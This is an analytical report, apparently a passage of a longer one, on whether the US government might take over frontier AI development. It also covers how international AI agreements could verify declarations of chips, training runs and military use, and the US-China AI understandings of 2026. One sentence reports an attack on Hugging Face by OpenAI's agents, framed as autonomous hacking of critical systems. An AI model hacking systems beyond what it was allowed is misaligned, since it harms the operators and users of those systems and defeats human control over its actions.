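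In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar also discusses an "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under this model, a US-led coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a multinational project. The participating governments would have a reason to watch each other, though more people would know the project's secrets.

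Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven safety features in case it does:

- Escalation of information: technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows certain dangerous abilities.
- Pauses: both staff and leaders can stop development, and staff must show that it is safe before each new stage.
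- Oversight: Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or block major decisions.
- Audit: internal auditors check how the project manages risks, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- Geopolitics: specialists follow rival projects and prepare for threats of attack or the theft of the weights.
- Verification: a dedicated team develops ways to check compliance with a future agreement to limit AI.
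- Automated research: the board sets limits on how much authority AI systems have when they do research for the project.

For urgent reports, she suggests a version of CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a dissent channel in which someone else argues the case for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Features like these would do more to help leaders who wanted to hear bad news than to constrain leaders who ignored it, so the board's legal independence matters most.

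Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with three alternatives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default and favours an international halt.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
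| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements. They think moving from lightly regulated companies to a national project would reduce the risk of misuse, because fewer people would have powerful models, but would increase the risks of war and dictatorship. Someone who worries most about terrorists using AI could accept every rating in the table and still prefer a national project to light regulation.

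### What would make a takeover more or less likely

Whether a government-run project is a good idea is a separate question from whether it will happen. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be slow at first and then act quickly, as they did in March 2020, when the United States shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. He names several possible triggers, including a frightening demonstration of what AI can do and the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies.

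Levin and Maas expected a similarly sudden change. They use "runway" for the point at which the main scientific problems of AGI are solved and the rest is engineering that many teams can work on in parallel. Before then, extra money achieves little. Once governments believe they have reached the runway, a crash program makes sense, and they may lose interest in cooperation.

Three developments could push the US government towards a takeover:

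The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was close to one of the triggers Aschenbrenner had described for a government-run project, autonomous hacking of critical systems, though the damage was limited. The White House responded to the year's incidents with a voluntary accord and a coordinating body. An attack that killed many people might lead to a government-run project, but it could also lead to strict regulation or a ban.

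A clear military advantage is one possible reason for a government to run its own project. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a director at RAND, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. Such a model might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that finds and exploits weaknesses in an enemy's defences. He recommended that the government study the technology, experiment with military uses and prepare plans for emergencies. He noted that AGI was "not being developed by government".

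When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from its competitors. A company's refusal to serve the government would be a much stronger reason for a takeover if that company were far ahead, or if all the leading companies refused.

A government-run project would also face considerable obstacles. Buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, researchers could resign, and a president who acted without Congress would probably lose in court. The government already gets much of what it wants by other means. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armed forces depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the government only buys these, and often isn't the largest customer. It argues that large-scale nationalization is costly and unnecessary for keeping secrets or staying ahead. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, so the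 likelihood of a government project depends largely on whether officials come to see AI as a weapon or as a general industrial technology.

Hadshar and Davidson answer another argument for inevitability, that training will become so expensive that only one project can survive. If revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two developers could split the market equally and both make a profit. Competition law also makes a private monopoly harder. They agree that the government will probably be heavily involved, but note that this can happen through contracts and partnerships.

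The Pentagon's 2027 budget request could make cost less of an obstacle. Richmond reports that it asks for $46 billion, spread over several years, for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for deploying frontier models on GenAI.mil. This is more than the $28 billion that matching OpenAI's research computing would have cost at the end of 2025. If Congress approved the money and the Pentagon spent most of it on its own chips, the government could afford a serious training program without buying a company. But the request also covers the use of companies' models, and it was public, which suggests that the Pentagon would be a large customer of AI companies rather than a secret competitor to them.

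### Forecasts

Aschenbrenner's forecast is the most detailed. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, a government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. By early December 2026, officials were more worried about AI than they had been in 2024, but there was no public sign that the companies were merging or that their researchers were moving to a secure site. His forecast allowed two more years for the project to get under way.

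A prediction market turned the forecast into a question, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* For a "yes", a US government project must meet all of these conditions:

- At least 200 core AGI researchers move to a secure location.
- The project is "primarily in the domain of national security".
- The project spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes.

Even the project in Epoch AI's estimate would cost only $732 billion, too little to meet the last condition. A real central project could therefore begin before 2029 and the answer would still be "no". Traders could reasonably give this question a much lower probability than they would give a central project of any size.

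Forecasters are most likely to disagree about whether the government would choose a central project over more rules and contracts, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, by the end of 2028, an incident or a military breakthrough makes the government seriously consider a takeover. If so, suppose there is a 15% chance that it chooses a central project and, if it does, a 60% chance that Congress, the courts and the companies let the project go ahead. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.6, or 4.5%. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a central project is the only plausible response might replace the 15% with 80%, which would raise the result to 24%.

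The events of 2026 support a figure closer to 15% than to 80%, because the government responded to each with measures less drastic than a takeover. A much worse shock could still change this, since none of these events killed many people or showed that one country was about to gain a decisive military advantage.

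## What does the answer change for declarations under an AI agreement?

If companies build the most capable AI models, the secrecy of classified programs may do less harm to an AI agreement than it seems. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agreement would rely on declarations of data centres, computing power or models.
2. States will leave classified work out of their declarations.
3. The most capable development is commercial, so the classified work is not the frontier.
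4. The declaration gap therefore matters less than people fear.

This works reasonably well for an agreement that limits the training of new models, but badly for one that limits how armed forces use AI, because the uses that worry people most are classified no matter who built the models.

### How well the argument holds up

The main proposals start from declarations but do not rely on them alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state reports where its AI chips are, inspectors count them, and cameras or devices on the chips confirm that they stay there. The paper recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that a state uses its declared computing power as it claims from checking that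 it has no large amount elsewhere. A gap in the declarations does less harm if inspectors or intelligence agencies can find the undeclared chips.

States sometimes disclose military secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1991 START I treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under a classified side agreement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities. The Soviet Union, however, hid its biological weapons program, Biopreparat.

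A state could make a partial declaration, giving the number of chips in a secret facility but not what they do. Its rival could then work out the most the facility could achieve. At 40% utilisation, for example, 5,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The rival could not make this calculation if the agreement exempted secret facilities of any size. Existing AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, often exempt military uses altogether, and negotiators might copy them.

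For now, good evidence supports the claim that companies build the most capable AI. Large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", according to the draft treaty. Belfield argues that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each controlled good in the nuclear trade has six to 59 manufacturers.

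A declaration that listed models would miss any unreleased model that officials had not heard of. A declaration of chips and planned training runs would be more likely to catch it, because an unreleased model needs the same kind of data centre as a released one. Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before each frontier training run. He notes that, until recently, governments learned of new models only from public announcements or when companies chose to tell them.

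### A coverage example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power able to train frontier models. Companies have 95 units, which the state declares, and classified programs have five, which it does not. The declarations cover 95% of the total. If a central project absorbs 60 of the companies' units, and the state classifies the project's work and stops declaring those units, coverage falls to 35%, even though nobody has built a new chip and satellites would show the same buildings as before.

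The damage depends on what the agreement requires after the takeover:

| Situation | Declared, including what the chips do | Declared by location only | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the central project | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| After it, if classified chips are exempt | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| After it, if chips must stay on the register | 35 | 60 | 5 |

In the last row, the rival still knows where 95 units are, but it does not know whether 60 of them are training a new model. Even under an exemption, the rival would have the old declarations and could guess that the chips were still there, but it would be less able to follow later purchases and moves.

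A percentage can also mislead because it doesn't show how the computing power is divided. If companies use half of their 95 units to serve customers and five companies share the rest equally, each has 9.5 units for research. The five classified units would then exceed half of one leading company's research computing, even with 95% coverage. A rival should therefore compare the undeclared part with the largest single developer as well as with the national total.

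### Military programs in the published proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers military computing in the most detail. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards superintelligence, so it sets limits far below the 2026 frontier. The limits apply to each state and to "any entity within its jurisdiction", including armies and companies.

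| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs a report in advance and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

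Grok 4's estimated training compute was 500 times the limit for a new model. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters and would then update it at least every 90 days. The register would include the clusters' locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers.

Under the draft, military and intelligence data centres would be monitored less intrusively but not exempted. They could have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. The draft acknowledges that some agencies may not want any monitoring, but argues that somebody must still confirm that these sites are not being used for prohibited training. It also warns that different rules for different sites could make the agreement seem unfair.

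A military training run above 10²² FLOP would be hard to fit into this system. The state would have to give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. The draft provides for access logs and on-site review to protect classified material, but it also requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. An intelligence agency training a model on intercepted messages would be very unlikely to accept this, so it would have to stay below the threshold, give up the run or cheat.

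The draft also has a weakness in its inspections of suspected secret sites, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own facility. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year, but every inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists only of those two countries. A veto would raise suspicion, however, and each state would still use its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other.

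*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists limits on military models among the rules states might want to verify. Such a rule could restrict the use of weapons data in training. But the paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working for months, and warns that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Its methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, so a state could put weapons data in the remaining 10%.

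*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a partial solution to the problem of secrecy. Some AI chips can create a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use it to test a secret model without seeing its weights or revealing their data to its owner. However, existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, according to the paper.

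Belfield describes a less intrusive check on data centres, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Belfield's reporting rules are for companies, so they would have to change if the allied project he also proposes took over the frontier developers.

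An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treat military activity very differently. Under nuclear safeguards, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military purposes, such as submarine propulsion. The chemical convention requires states to declare and destroy the chemical weapons their armed forces hold. An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear rules could leave a large gap in what states declare, while one modelled on the chemical rules would require them to reveal much more.

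### Military variants of declared models

A state can make a military variant of a declared model with so little extra computing that outsiders would probably not notice. The Pentagon's discussions about training companies' models on classified data suggest this is realistic. Declarations could therefore be accurate about every large training run and still omit the version that matters most in a war.

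The draft treaty's separate limit on further training is meant to stop large modifications. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights were public. The draft therefore assumes that no one could prevent people from using them.

Smaller modifications would still be legal. A state could keep 16 H100s outside declared facilities, and the authors calculate that these could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens, or some eight million intelligence reports of 2,000 tokens each. The same chips could reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days, but the state would have to report that run.

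A rival that could test the declared model would know roughly how good a variant was at reasoning or programming, but might badly underestimate its skill at finding submarines or attacking a particular network.

An agreement that aims only to slow general AI progress can tolerate military variants of AI models and needs to cover only training, including large-scale post-training. If the aim is to prevent dangerous military applications, the agreement must also cover how models are used, because the training needed to make these variants is too small to detect reliably.

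Use is much harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know about every copy of a model and monitor what each one was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely. This would not work if the army already had a copy in its own sealed facility. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, only two kinds of hardware seem able to verify small-scale use: security features built into chips, and separate devices that copy the data passing between chips. Most of this hardware is not ready.

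### Company work under classified contracts

A government can also classify work done inside a company, by paying for a secret training run under contract. The company would keep its chips, staff and name, but an agreement that exempted classified work would not cover the run.

In the coverage example, suppose the government orders a secret run that takes 20 of the 95 commercial units. Coverage drops to 75% without a takeover. When the run ends, the company can return the chips to commercial work and the state can declare them again. The usual requirement for separate facilities would slow such switches, but a government determined to evade an agreement could relax its own security rules.

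The problem comes from letting each state decide how much to exempt. A company might even welcome a classified contract as a way to avoid foreign inspectors. The draft treaty largely avoids this problem because its limits depend on the number of chips and the amount of training, not on the customer or purpose.

To avoid a loophole, an agreement must cover training under government contracts on the same terms as commercial training. If a contract lets the government run an existing model but not train one, the loophole matters only for agreements that also restrict use.

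### A takeover after the declarations

A state could truthfully declare its companies' computing power and later take control of it. Barnett and Scher see no credible way for today's light regulation to last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, declarations that assume companies build the most capable AI could quickly become outdated.

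Regular reports would be too slow to reveal what a state did with seized chips. If a government seized the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in late 2025 and could use them all in one training run, it could repeat Grok 4's run in about nine days. In the 90 days between updates of the draft treaty's register, it could complete a run about ten times as large. These estimates are crude because the chips are spread over several sites and a run of that size would need preparation.

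The register might not change, because it would list the chips' locations, types and connections, but the draft does not require it to identify their owner or user. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but a government can take over a data centre without moving any.

The draft treaty relies mainly on continuous monitoring to deal with this. Inspectors and devices would stay at the data centre whoever owned it, so a new owner would have to deceive or remove them. Removing them would clearly warn the other side. The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production, so that a state could not build up a large surplus before leaving the agreement.

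Even so, the agreement could make a takeover easier. With a complete register, officials would know where every large group of chips was, and under the draft, smaller groups would be moved into fewer buildings. The draft does not require governments to own the chips, but it suggests that the United States might use its power to take private property, with compensation, to bring the chips together.

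To deal with a rapid takeover, an agreement must cover both training and use. Monitoring can stop the state from training a stronger model on the seized chips, but not from using the models it has just acquired, whose weights officials could immediately copy to another facility.

A debate in Congress would usually give other countries some warning of a government takeover in the United States, while a takeover in China might involve no public step. The same declaration could therefore stay reliable for longer in the United States than in China.

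### Different frontiers in different countries

Companies may do a larger share of the best work in one country than in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 40 units of computing power, 24 in companies and 16 in secret state programs. If both countries exempt classified work, China declares 60% of its computing power and the United States declares 95%. China would then have 16 undeclared units and the United States five, even though China's total is much smaller. American negotiators would probably reject such an exemption. If the United States then set up its central project, it would have 65 undeclared units, and China would have the stronger complaint.

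The word "commercial" also means different things in China and the United States. The Chinese state has so much power over companies that American officials would learn little about who controlled a data centre from seeing it listed as private. China could complain in turn that the leading American companies do not release their weights.

If only one country could reach the frontier, an agreement might be unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that with strict export controls and very strong protection of model weights, the United States could govern frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while. But China's best public models are only months behind, so it would be risky to assume this.

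An agreement between unequal sides needs to cover both training and use, with the same rules for companies and governments. If it covered only company training, a state could gain an advantage by moving its best AI work into government programs. If it covered training but not use, the side whose companies work more closely with its military could put new models to military use sooner.

### The US-China understandings of 2026

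The United States and China began discussing AI more regularly in 2026, but they published no system of declarations. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Their September meeting in Washington produced more detail. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major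 breakthroughs. Analysts still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

If a company's AI caused an incident, its government could use the incident channel to warn the other side only after learning of the incident, perhaps from the company. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would therefore make the channel more useful. If a classified system caused the incident, the government would probably know sooner but would have a strong reason to say nothing.

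Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope was unclear because Bessent, as The Straits Times reported his words, spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

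China's public account was vaguer than Bessent's. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a specific rule about military operations.

The leaders did not include the understanding in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published account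 of the meeting.

Human involvement could also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer could count as involved while approving every recommendation within seconds and exercising little judgement.

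The November understanding is a rule about how AI is used, so it is almost no easier to verify if companies build the most capable AI. China could know about every American training run and still not know whether an officer had approved a particular strike. The software that recommends a target may run on a few chips inside a command post, and the records of who approved the strike would normally be secret, so coverage of 95% would be no better than 35% for checking this rule.

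The two governments could build a little confidence without revealing operations by defining "major military action", publishing their rules for human approval, and keeping protected records that both sides could examine after an accident. They had announced none of these measures by the end of November. VOA also reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Each country is therefore more likely, in the near future, to rely on its own spies and satellites than to admit international inspectors.
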